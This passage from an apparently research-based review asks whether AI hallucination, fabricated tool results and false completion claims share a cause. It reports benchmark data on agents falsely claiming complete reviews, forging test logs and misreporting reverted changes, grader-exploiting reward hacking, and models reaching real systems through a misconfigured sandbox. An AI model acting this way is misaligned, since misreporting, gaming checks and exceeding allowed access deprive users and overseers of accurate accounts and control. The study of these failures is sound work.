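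This explains bad code better than it explains false reports. An agent that has written code only for the visible tests can truthfully say that the tests pass. The closest link to a false completion claim is the grader that accepts printed text, because a program can then earn the reward by printing that the tests passed. If the grader only runs the tests, a false final message scores the same as an honest one. Training on that task would neither teach the false message nor remove it, so its cause would have to lie elsewhere, perhaps in pretraining or in other tasks where someone grades the report.

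Limits on length can reward an agent for stopping early. Suppose training allows 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), but a job with ten parts needs 120,000. An agent that keeps working runs out of tokens before it can report, and scores nothing. An agent that stops after seven parts can still write a report and may get some credit. Like the pressures that Greenblatt and Singhal suspect, a limit explains only why the agent stops. An honest report that seven parts are finished is as short as a false report that all ten are, so the agent has a reason to lie only if the grader scores the false report at least as well as the honest one.

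### A lucky guess and a fooled grader

The best argument for separate causes is that a guessed fact may be true. Suppose a model guesses the answers to 100 obscure questions and gets 30 right. A perfectly accurate grader that deducts nothing for errors will give it 30 points, but would give it none for admitting 100 times that it didn't know. Now suppose an agent claims on 100 jobs to have run tests that it never ran. A perfectly accurate grader would reject all 100 claims because they are false, so the agent can earn points for them only from a grader it can fool. In the inequality from the previous section, *p* is the chance that a guess is right in the first case and the chance that a false claim goes undetected in the second.

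A fabricated tool result falls between these cases. "The database returned 14 degrees" contains one claim about the temperature and another about where the figure came from. If the database returned nothing, the second claim is false even if the temperature happens to be 14 degrees.

| Claim | Could it be true? | Does it pay if the grader is perfectly accurate? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guessed birthday | Yes | Yes, if errors cost nothing | Deduct points for wrong answers |
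| "The database returned 14 degrees", when it returned nothing | The temperature could be right, but the source is false | Yes, if the grader checks only the temperature | Let the grader see the transcript |
| "I ran the tests", when no test ran | No | No | Let the grader see the transcript |

The transcript is little help in checking a birthday the model gave from memory, because there is no tool call to compare it with. Larger deductions do little to prevent a false test report, as calculated earlier.

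Researchers have built graders that use the transcript. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes one that looks for the tool call behind each value in an answer and flags values without one as fabricated. In *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026), a model reads the agent's whole run and assesses, among other things, whether the agent invented tool results or file names. The training method in *ARCHER* (2026) scores calculator use separately from the final answer. On problems that need a calculator, the model can earn 0.2 points for calling it, 0.2 for pairing its calls with recorded outputs and 0.6 for staying consistent with what the calculator computes. A correct answer based on invented arithmetic would therefore lose most of these points. None of these methods would stop a model from guessing a fact such as a birthday.

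The division is less clear for some claims. "All tests pass" is different from "I ran the tests", because code can pass tests that nobody has run. An agent that says it without checking is guessing, and an accurate grader that ran the tests would sometimes find the guess correct. Some factual hallucinations, meanwhile, depend on a grader missing the error. When a question has no correct source, every citation a model offers is false. Naboulsi trained a simple grader on surface features of citations, without data on whether the sources existed. The grader preferred the output of the further-trained models 86% of the time, mainly because they cited more. The remedy is to look up the sources, which is closer to reading a transcript than to changing a deduction.

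### Exploiting a gap or inventing something

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about programming. A coding agent works from a list of requirements and a set of assumptions about where its program will run, and both always leave something out. The paper uses "reward hacking" for cases where a program scores well because of such an omission, and "hallucination" for cases where the agent adds something false, such as a requirement that nobody wanted or a function that does not exist.

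Krentsel and colleagues' main example is a key-value store, a database that saves each value under a name and uses the name to look it up. An automated optimiser made one about six times faster by not saving the values. The benchmark used predictable values, so the program could recreate them when asked, and it passed every correctness test. Nobody had written down that the store must keep whatever values its users supply. They contrast this with an agent that calls a nonexistent compression function, where "nothing rewarded the fabrication" and a test in the real environment would catch it at once.

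This partly supports separate causes. Nothing in that job rewarded the invented function, but earlier training might still have rewarded plausible guesses, as Kalai and colleagues argue in the case of facts. Krentsel and colleagues are also writing about invented functions and requirements, and a false test report is harder to classify. The agent has invented a test run, which resembles hallucination, but it benefits from the invention if the evaluator trusts the report and accepts the program.

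Krentsel and colleagues classify one incident as both reward hacking and hallucination. In three of 141,006 evaluation runs, Claude models reached the internet through a misconfigured environment and got into the real systems of three organisations. The incident counts as reward hacking because the access helped with the assigned exercise, and as hallucination because the models carried on as if the real systems were part of the simulation. Two separate causes can therefore act in one run, so finding two failures together does not show that they share a cause.

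### How separate incentives could still teach one habit

A defender of the single-cause view can accept nearly all of this. The person who designs a grader can distinguish a claim that scored well by luck from one that fooled the grader, but the training algorithm receives only the score. In both cases a confident claim scored better than admitting ignorance or failure, so the algorithm makes such claims more likely. The score contains no information that would limit this change to questions about birthdays or to test reports.

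The work on factual hallucination gives this reply some support. Kalai and colleagues describe language models as "always in exam mode". SWE-bench grades software repairs as pass or fail, just as factual quizzes grade answers. Kalai and colleagues also note that language models used as graders sometimes accept long, wrong answers, even in mathematics. A model could learn from a single mathematics benchmark both that guessing can raise its score and that a persuasive wrong answer can pass.

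Some evidence suggests that habits learned from bad graders can spread. In an experiment Naboulsi cites, Qi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on 80 tasks they knew a model could exploit, and it then misbehaved in situations far from those tasks. But they had chosen the tasks for their flaws, and they did not examine fake citations. A habit can also depend closely on its setting, since one added instruction cut the share of questions GPT-5-mini declined from 63.2% to 1.5%. A model that responds this strongly to the stated scoring of a quiz might learn quite different habits for quizzes and work reports.

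## Whether models and tasks prone to one failure are prone to the others

If a single tendency to appear successful causes all three failures, the models that most often claim to have read unopened files should also most often make up birthdays. A model could do badly on one failure and well on another if they have separate causes. Researchers can check this without knowing how developers trained the models, by testing many models for several failures and comparing the rankings.

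### What a correlation can and cannot show

General capability could make models rank similarly on all three failures even if no shared disposition causes them. A weak model knows fewer facts, misreads more tool outputs and leaves more jobs unfinished, so it has more occasions for every kind of false claim. A developer's overall care could have the same effect. Suppose one company checks all its training graders closely and another checks none. The careful company's models will do much better on every test, so pooling both companies' models will produce a strong correlation, even if each of the careless company's models learned three unrelated habits from three unrelated graders.

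A missing correlation wouldn't prove that the failures have separate causes either. A developer might train hard against false facts, because users complain about them, and ignore how its models report their own work. Those models would then rank well on factual accuracy and badly on honest reporting, even if both failures began as one disposition. Small samples are another problem, because with about a dozen models, a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, has to reach roughly 0.6 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

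A more capable model fails less often, but that alone does not make it more honest about its failures. Researchers can remove some of the effect of capability by counting only the cases in which a model failed. For facts, they can take the questions a model did not answer correctly and measure how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. For work reports, they can take the jobs it left unfinished and measure how often it hid this.

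### Unfinished reviews in twelve models

Smyth and colleagues measured work reports in this way with OverclaimBench, a benchmark of five review jobs that an agent could complete. Three involve code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of a cloud configuration, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release. The other two are checking a collection of mathematical proofs and turning a software team's backlog into a plan. The smallest jobs have 100 files and the largest has more than 500 documents. The longest set of files filled only 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models, so those models didn't have to skip files for lack of room. The instructions put no pressure on the agents and asked them to report how they had scoped the review.

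Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own command-line programs, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs.

A program searched each agent's tool outputs for lines that occurred in only one file. It counted a file as seen if even one of that file's unique lines appeared, so the test was very lenient. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of unseen files. It labelled a run an explicit overclaim if the agent falsely claimed to have read everything, an omission if the agent didn't mention the gap, and an admission if the agent mentioned it. Smyth and colleagues count overclaims and omissions as misleading.

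Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those incomplete reviews were misleading. The percentages in the table are shares of each model's incomplete reviews.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Explicit overclaim | Omission | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 65.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60 of 100 | 58.3% | 8.3% | 66.7% |
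| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57 of 100 | 73.7% | 8.8% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 of 100 | 64.0% | 18.7% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67 of 100 | 62.7% | 22.4% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82 of 100 | 34.1% | 56.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 94.9% |
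| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 56.4% | 39.7% | 96.2% |

The models' honesty ranking depends heavily on whether failing to mention a gap counts as dishonest. Grok-4.6 seldom made an explicit false claim, but in about two thirds of its incomplete reviews it didn't mention that the review was incomplete. Opus 5 always addressed coverage, but what it said was false more often than true. A test that counted only explicit false claims would rank Grok-4.6 as the most honest of the twelve models.

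Models that skipped more files were not clearly more likely to hide it. The rank correlation between the share of reviews a model left incomplete and the share of those incomplete reviews that were misleading is 0.33, which could easily be chance with eleven models. This was calculated for this reference from the published counts and excludes Gemini, which did only two of the jobs. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the more thorough models but misled in 95% of its incomplete reviews.

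Capability doesn't explain the differences well. Smyth and colleagues found no sign that more capable models within the Claude or GPT family were more honest about incomplete reviews. Models from the same developer sometimes have similar rates. All three GPT-5.6 models are above 90%, and the two GLM models are within two points of each other, but the three Claude models range from 59.0% to 82.7%. The command-line programs the models ran in may account for some of the differences between companies, but GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran in the same program and still differ by 20 points. Much of the rest presumably comes from training. A flaw in OpenAI's graders would explain the high GPT-5.6 rates just as well as a general disposition would.

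Smyth and colleagues also ran six of the models another 1,200 times, requiring subagents (extra agents that each take on part of a job) in 600 runs and forbidding them in the other 600. Requiring subagents raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3% and reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%, but the number of misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183.

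Some reports may have remained misleading because the main agent did not know what its subagents had skipped. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without checking them.

The false reports hid missed defects. Each job contained one to four planted defects, such as stored payment-card numbers or a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted the gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users at least knew that the review was partial.

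In one follow-up on the proof review, Smyth and colleagues found that a model made false statements about both the proof and its own checking. They gave the model only the file with the faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step in its correct, standard form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of verifying the proof as written. If so, one shortcut produced both errors, and it need not have involved any drive to appear successful.

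The five jobs are a narrow and demanding sample. Smyth and colleagues designed them mainly by trying them out on Claude Opus, and simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates also varied widely between jobs, so different jobs might change the ranking.

### Factual hallucination in similar models

*AA-Omniscience* provides a comparable measure for facts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks each model 6,000 questions on 42 topics. It defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly. A model that knows very little can therefore have a low rate if it declines most of the questions it can't answer. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in this version, at 1%.

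The published scores allow a rough estimate for one of the twelve models in OverclaimBench. Claude Fable 5 answered 65% of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis also gives each model a net score, in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable 5 was not among the top three on this score, so it scored no more than 43. It must therefore have answered at least 22% of the questions wrongly, which is roughly 60% or more of those it did not get right.

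Fable 5 therefore usually guessed when it lacked a fact and usually misled when it left a review unfinished. The single-cause view predicts this combination, but the combination is weak evidence for that view. Every model in OverclaimBench misled in more than half of its incomplete reviews, so Fable 5 would probably have scored badly on that test however it handled factual questions.

Some newer models guess much less. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of only 11% on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Artificial Analysis' October 2026 revision of the test, which removed questions that had become too easy. Its net score of 54 implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and fewer than 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% right, but its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%.

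The closest models in OverclaimBench ranked in the opposite order, with misleading rates of 75.5% for Fable 5 and 85.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This would be evidence against a shared disposition if the models were the same, but Google may have changed a great deal between Gemini 3.1 and Gemini 4.

There are too few figures here for a meaningful rank correlation between factual hallucination and overclaiming. A good comparison would also test the same models at the same settings. Here, Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 at maximum effort with Claude Opus 4.8 as a fallback, while Smyth and colleagues ran it at high effort in Claude Code. Developers are well placed to make the comparison, since some now track both hallucinations and false reports. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for false completion claims, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6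 lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic.

### Changes from one release to the next

Comparing successive models from one developer removes some of the differences between companies. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 on factual questions but had a higher hallucination rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 also went beyond the user's intent more often during coding, though still rarely. Both measures got worse in one release, as a shared cause would predict. But this does not show that false facts and false reports rose together, because an agent can go beyond its instructions and truthfully report that it did.

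OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident to check whether a model stays within its permitted limits when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded those limits in 48% of cases when it ran without safeguards, while the next-generation GPT-6 Astra never exceeded them in the test.

OpenAI's later *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. If both problems came from a tendency to try to look successful, as the single-cause view suggests, we would most naturally expect them to improve together.

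The results could still be consistent with a single cause. A model that no longer takes forbidden shortcuts will get stuck more often, so it will have more obstacles to mention or leave out. It could then omit more of them without having become less honest. OpenAI may also have trained the models directly against improper actions but not against omissions. Counting omissions per obstacle encountered would help separate these explanations.

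### Two kinds of invention in the same models

Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, compared two kinds of invention in the same 17 open-weight models. They wrote 270 programming requests that no program could satisfy and 91 similar but possible ones. Some of the impossible requests named a package (a library of ready-made code) that nobody had published. Others asked for something theoretically impossible, such as counting the exact number of distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Each model gave one written response, without tools or an agent loop.

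Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. Overall, the models invented something in 54% of their responses to the impossible requests and refused in 31%. In the rest, they gave grounded answers, such as using the real package when the request had misspelled its name.

Inventing a package is a factual hallucination about the world. Writing a program and describing it as doing something impossible is closer to a false completion claim, because the model misdescribes its own work. In 43% of the hallucinations, the code would have compiled and run, and only a comment, a name or the explanation was false. This was true of 80% of the hallucinations on theoretical impossibilities but 18% of those on nonexistent packages and features. Unlike the agents in OverclaimBench, these models had no record of actions that contradicted their claims, so the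 claims might have been genuine mistakes about what the programs do.

Larger models did better on both kinds of request, but by very different amounts. The table shows how often the models invented something. Its last column covers packages for the programming languages JavaScript and Rust, which the column before it also includes.

| Size in parameters | Models | Theoretical impossibilities | Nonexistent packages and features | JavaScript and Rust packages |
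|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion or fewer | 4 | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 8 | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 5 | 32% | 61% | 85% |

OpenAI's open models gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B make the cleanest comparison because they share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The 120B model fabricated answers slightly less often on theoretical impossibilities (26% against 30%), but about as often on nonexistent packages and features (80% against 79%). DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, complied with every request for a nonexistent JavaScript or Rust package.

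Missing information explains much of this. Textbooks explain why a computer can't count distinct items in fixed memory, so a larger model can learn that from training documents, but hardly any document says that a particular package does not exist. If a general drive to comply were the only cause, knowing more theory would not have made much difference.

Dasu and colleagues found that models that invented more on the impossible requests also invented more on the possible ones, with a correlation of 0.64, and they take this as a sign of a general disposition to fabricate. Their table suggests that the correlation mostly reflects some models being less capable overall. The six models that invented most on the impossible requests include the four smallest, and all six invented something on 4% to 16% of the possible requests. Ten of the other eleven did so on 2% or fewer. MiniMax-M3 is the exception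 at 9%, but nearly all of that appears to come from prompts on which it reached its output limit before answering, which Dasu and colleagues count as hallucination.

The correlation falls to 0.51 when calculated from the models' ranks instead of their raw rates. This figure is also this reference's own calculation. Among the eleven stronger models, there is no positive relationship.

Differences between requests accounted for 34% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between models for 15%. At least 16 of the 17 models failed on each of 33 requests, most of which named plausible packages. These figures only describe how models differ, so they would not reveal a disposition that all 17 shared.

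The wording of the requests offers a small test of whether the models were trying to please. Models invented material in 52% of responses to requests that mentioned a deadline and 56% of responses to requests attributed to a technical lead, both close to the average. Wording that made the task sound routine, such as a request for internal documentation, raised the rate to 64%. The two friendliest question formats had rates of 43% and 44%. A model trying to look successful might react more to pressure than to routine wording. The results fit better with the explanation that models assume a task presented as settled must be possible, though the differences between some of the formats are within the margin of error.

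In 19% of hallucinations, the model warned that the package might not exist or that the task might be impossible, then wrote the code anyway. The three models that hallucinated least did this in 29% of their hallucinations, compared with 4% for the two oldest models. Missing information can't fully explain these responses, because the model had already identified the problem.

### Failures in real coding work

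Reports from users show which failures cause trouble in practice. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 issues users filed about widely used coding models and confirmed 547 safety failures. They gave an incident more than one label if it involved more than one failure.

| Label | What the agent did | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Claimed an action or investigation without evidence of having done it | 86 |
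| Fabrication | Also forged evidence, such as a false test log | 53 |
| False assurance | Presented flawed or unchecked work with great confidence | 50 |
| API hallucination | Called a function that a real library does not contain | 10 |
| Package hallucination | Imported a library that does not exist | 1 |

The label "deception" refers to the output, not to intent. Package hallucinations are almost absent in these reports, although the models that Dasu and colleagues tested produced them constantly. One reason is that Dasu and colleagues put the false names into their requests. Another is probably that a nonexistent package causes an error when a developer tries to install it, so the developer fixes the problem without filing a report. A false test log can go unnoticed until it causes serious damage. The counts therefore reflect which failures users report more than how often models produce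 them.

Some incidents contain more than one failure. One developer told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add code without changing anything that already existed. The agent changed a configuration file, then falsely claimed to have reversed the change. It also added a library without checking that it would work on the developer's hosting service, and the live system crashed. The false claim contradicted what the agent had done, whereas the choice of library may have been a mistaken assumption.

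Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a broader sample of 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 software projects. They confirmed 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misreported its own work in 22.58% of them, typically by claiming success too early. It had written faulty code in 17.82% and misdiagnosed a technical problem in 11.56%. Tang and colleagues did not compare models, because most of the records didn't name the model and nearly all of the rest involved Claude.

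In their data, faulty code and inaccurate reports appeared in the same session 1.20 times as often as they would by chance. If each occurred in 20% of sessions, for example, both would occur together in 4% by chance and in 4.8% at the observed rate. We would expect some link even without a common disposition, because an agent's claim that its code works is false only when the code is broken. Given that, 1.20 is a fairly weak association. But the data include an inaccurate report only if the developer noticed it and complained, and many others may have gone unnoticed.

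Faulty code and inaccurate reports both appear to have been more common per turn among developers who worked with an agent inside a code editor than among those who gave it larger jobs through a command line. Developers objected more often in editors, with 0.132 episodes per turn against 0.051. Faulty code made up 22.89% of the episodes in editors and 8.49% on the command line, while inaccurate reports made up 20.36% and 26.66%. Multiplying these shares by the rates suggests that, per turn, faulty code was about seven times as common in editors and inaccurate reports about twice as common. The agents, tasks and users also differed between the two settings.

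Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per turn fell, as did the share of episodes involving faulty code, but the share involving inaccurate reports rose. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward correct code and the appearance of completion more readily than honest reporting, which is hard to measure. However, the rise was not statistically significant within editor sessions or command-line sessions taken separately. Command-line sessions already had a higher share of inaccurate reports and became more common over the period, which could account for part of the increase.

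## Whether training that worsens one failure worsens the others

Training a small model on school mathematics can make it invent tool results more often. Training on competition mathematics can make a model answer unanswerable questions, including factual ones, that it would previously have declined. Both experiments avoid most of the problems with comparing finished models, because the developer and starting knowledge are the same before and after training. Neither experiment measured false completion claims. The best evidence on those comes from training on code, where researchers have tested models' honesty but not whether they guess facts.

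### Invented tools after mathematics training

*The Reasoning Trap* tests whether training a model to reason makes it more likely to invent tools. The experiments cover 296 tools and use requests that can't be answered without the right one. In the missing-tool test, the model has no tools, but the user asks it to use one by name, for example to find a restaurant's address. The model fails if it makes up the tool and its output. In the irrelevant-tool test, the model has one tool, which doesn't help, such as a calculator when the user wants the weather. It fails if it uses the calculator anyway or invents a better tool. Another language model judges the responses.

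The missing-tool test measures fabricated tool results fairly directly, though a user who names a tool implies that it exists, which may make fabrication more likely. The irrelevant-tool test mixes false claims with poor tool choices. A model that actually calls a calculator to find out the weather has chosen the wrong tool, but it has not yet made a false claim.

The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on tasks that require tools. Its failure rate on the missing-tool test rose from 34.8% to 90.2%. This alone is weak evidence for a shared cause, because a model rewarded for calling tools may simply call them everywhere.

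The paper's clearest case of transfer came when the researchers trained the same starting model on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that involve no tools. As training went on, the model solved more of the problems but also failed more often on both tool tests. They conclude that rewarding confident step-by-step reasoning gives a model a general tendency to fill gaps with plausible but unsupported content.

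They also compared the model's activations before and after the GSM8K training, using a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1. On mathematics problems the score stayed above 0.9 in every layer, but on tool requests it fell below 0.75 in some early and middle layers. Training on mathematics had therefore changed how the model processed tool requests more than how it processed mathematics. But the comparison covered only these two kinds of input. Activations on unrelated requests, such as requests for recipes, might have shifted just as much, in which case the change would not be specific to tools.

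A simple classifier applied to the trained model's later layers could also distinguish correct responses from invented ones, but only weakly. It was right roughly 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### How much of the effect comes from reasoning

To find out whether reasoning or reinforcement learning was responsible, the researchers trained the model on the tool tasks twice, once requiring it to write out its reasoning before acting and once having it call tools directly. The tasks, scoring and settings were the same in both runs. The table also shows two attempts to repair the model that had learned to reason.

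| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Failures, missing tool | Failures, irrelevant tool | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without a reasoning step | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with a reasoning step | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| Reasoning model, told to use only the tools provided | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Reasoning model, after preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

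Both runs used the same scoring, so the incentive alone can't explain why one model invented so much more than the other. But the model that reasoned also learned much more. Its task reward rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the model that acted directly, so some of the extra invention may have come from a larger change to the model. For each 0.01 of reward gained, failures on the missing-tool test rose by about 2.4 percentage points with reasoning and 1.1 without. On that rough measure, the extra learning would account for a little under half of the increase. A fairer test would compare the two runs at points where they had earned the same reward.

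The comparison also used tool tasks, so it does not show whether the reasoning step caused the increase after mathematics training.

Results from finished models are more mixed. The researchers tested two models that their developer had trained to imitate the output of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. They also tested two Qwen3 models, which let the user switch written reasoning on and off.

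| Comparison | Failures, missing tool | Failures, irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary and distilled | 34.8% and 74.3% | 54.7% and 78.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary and distilled | 62.5% and 96.3% | 99.7% and 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 4.1% and 5.4% | 36.2% and 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.1% and 8.8% | 46.6% and 50.7% |

The distilled models did much worse on the missing-tool test, but they may not have started from the same versions as the ordinary models, so other differences in training could explain part of the gap. Comparing Qwen3 with thinking on and off isolates the effect of reasoning better, and most of the changes are small. On the missing-tool test, the 8-billion-parameter model failed 12 out of 296 times with thinking off and 16 with it on, a difference that could easily be chance. Only its increase on the irrelevant-tool test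 is clearly too large to be chance.

Switching thinking on changes what a model writes before it answers but not its weights, so the Qwen3 results don't show what reasoning training did to these models. They do show that a model can have a reasoning mode and still invent a missing tool in fewer than one case in ten. When a tool exists but fails, reasoning can even reduce fabrication.

A general decline in following instructions doesn't explain the increase either. After tool training with a reasoning step, the model's score on IFEval, a test of simple instructions, fell only from 62.4 to 59.8. Its score on ComplexBench, which combines several constraints in one request, fell from 60.8 to 59.4. Its score on a separate test of tool use over several turns rose from 13.6 to 23.5, even though it had become much worse at recognising when it had no tools.

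Telling this model to use only the tools provided made almost no difference, but preference training worked better. The researchers trained the model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one in each pair more likely. When the necessary tool was missing, the preferred response was to say so, and the rejected one was to invent the tool and its output. Other pairs favoured calling an available tool over refusing to help, so that the model would not learn to decline everything.

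The preference training removed about three fifths of the increase in failures on the missing-tool test, but also nearly half of the gain in task reward. The researchers tried only one instruction and one kind of preference training, both on a single model, which is too little evidence for their claim that this trade-off is unavoidable.

### Unanswerable questions after mathematics training

*The Reasoning Trap* did not test factual hallucination. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested something closer to it: whether mathematics training makes models stop declining questions that have no answer. They trained four open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 40,000 competition problems. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. A correct answer earned one point, and a wrong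 answer or "I don't know" earned nothing.

They then gave the models 600 unanswerable mathematics word problems written by other researchers, 246 altered competition problems, and 1,032 factual questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens are located. All four models declined less often than before, in some cases by more than 80%.

In a second set of runs, Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the point. OpenAI's o3-mini made these by deleting a key fact, making a condition vague or introducing a contradiction. In one problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, leaving an average of 35 7/17. The altered version doesn't give the starting number, so it has no unique answer. A model with ordinary training assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. The same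 model trained on the mixture identified both the starting number and the count as unknown, and declined to answer.

| Model | Word problems declined, ordinary training | Word problems declined, 10% unanswerable | Factual questions declined, ordinary training | Factual questions declined, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
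| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

Mathematics training therefore changed how often the models declined factual questions, even though the training contained none. Ordinary training made the models decline fewer of them, while adding unanswerable mathematics problems made three of the four models decline most of them.

The result is less impressive than it looks in the table. Recognising that nobody knows where aliens live is different from recognising that you don't remember a birthday, and only the second matters for most factual hallucination. All five answerable test sets were mathematics, so a model that had learned to decline every factual question would have scored 100% on the factual set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 99% could therefore reflect good judgement or blanket refusal. The reward also counted only the exact phrase "I don't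 know", given in place of an answer, as declining, so the models may partly have learned when to use that phrase. Shi and colleagues also checked a sample of the problems altered by o3-mini and found that about 13% were not correctly altered.

The added problems lowered accuracy, though by less than the preference training in *The Reasoning Trap* lowered task reward. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90% to 88% and its instruction-trained version from 90% to 85%. On 40 problems from a 2023 American competition, the four models lost between 3 and 10 percentage points. Most changes on the other mathematics tests were smaller.

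The scoring could explain part of this loss. Suppose a model puts the chance that a problem is unanswerable at *q*, and would solve it with probability *s* if it is answerable. Answering then earns (1 − *q*)*s* on average and declining earns *q*, so declining is better when

*q* > *s* / (1 + *s*).

If the model solves such problems 70% of the time, it should decline only when *q* is above 41%. If it solves them 10% of the time, the threshold falls to about 9%. Because 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, the model would then do better to decline these problems even if it saw nothing wrong with them. In ordinary training every problem has an answer, so *q* is zero and the model never does better by declining.

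### A habit of always answering

The results of the mathematics experiments could have a simpler explanation than a drive to look successful. Suppose a model attempts one problem eight times and gives two right answers, four wrong answers and two "I don't know"s. A right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, so the average is 0.25. GRPO, the algorithm used in the GSM8K experiment, compares each attempt's score with the group average and makes the better attempts more likely. The six attempts that gave an answer average 0.33, while the two that declined average 0. Training therefore favours answering over declining, even though most of the answers were wrong.

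*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tests whether the Price equation from evolutionary biology can track changes like this in small language models. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait is proportional to the trait's covariance with success. For the eight attempts, the covariance is the share that answered times the share that declined times the difference between their average scores, or 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.33, which is about 0.06. Because the covariance is positive, answering becomes more common even though it isn't part of the scoring rule.

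The same calculation shows why the habit can be hard to reverse. As declining becomes rare, the covariance shrinks towards zero whatever the scoring rule. A model that never says "I don't know" during training is never rewarded for it. This may be why adding unanswerable problems hardly changed the smallest model, although that model may also have been too weak to recognise that they were unanswerable.

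A habit of always answering would explain both mathematics results. A model with this habit gives an address when asked to look up a restaurant's address through a tool it lacks, and names a place when asked where aliens live. One learned disposition would then cause two of the failures, which is more overlap than the view of separate causes usually allows. But Greenblatt describes a different disposition, which he blames on graders that can't tell good work from work that looks good. Mathematics graders have an answer key, so a persuasive solution with the wrong final number earned nothing in Shi and colleagues' training.

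Such a habit also doesn't explain most false completion claims. An agent that has opened 11 of 80 files can use its transcript to say what it did, so it doesn't have to decline to answer in order to be honest. Training on solvable jobs could still teach a related habit of ending every report with a claim of success, if no other ending was ever rewarded, but neither set of experiments tested this.

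Reasoning training doesn't have to create the habit of guessing. GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model, and it declined to answer 63.2% of SimpleQA questions when nobody told it to guess. OpenAI may have rewarded declining on some training questions, or corrected the habit afterwards.

### From following the grader to lying about the work

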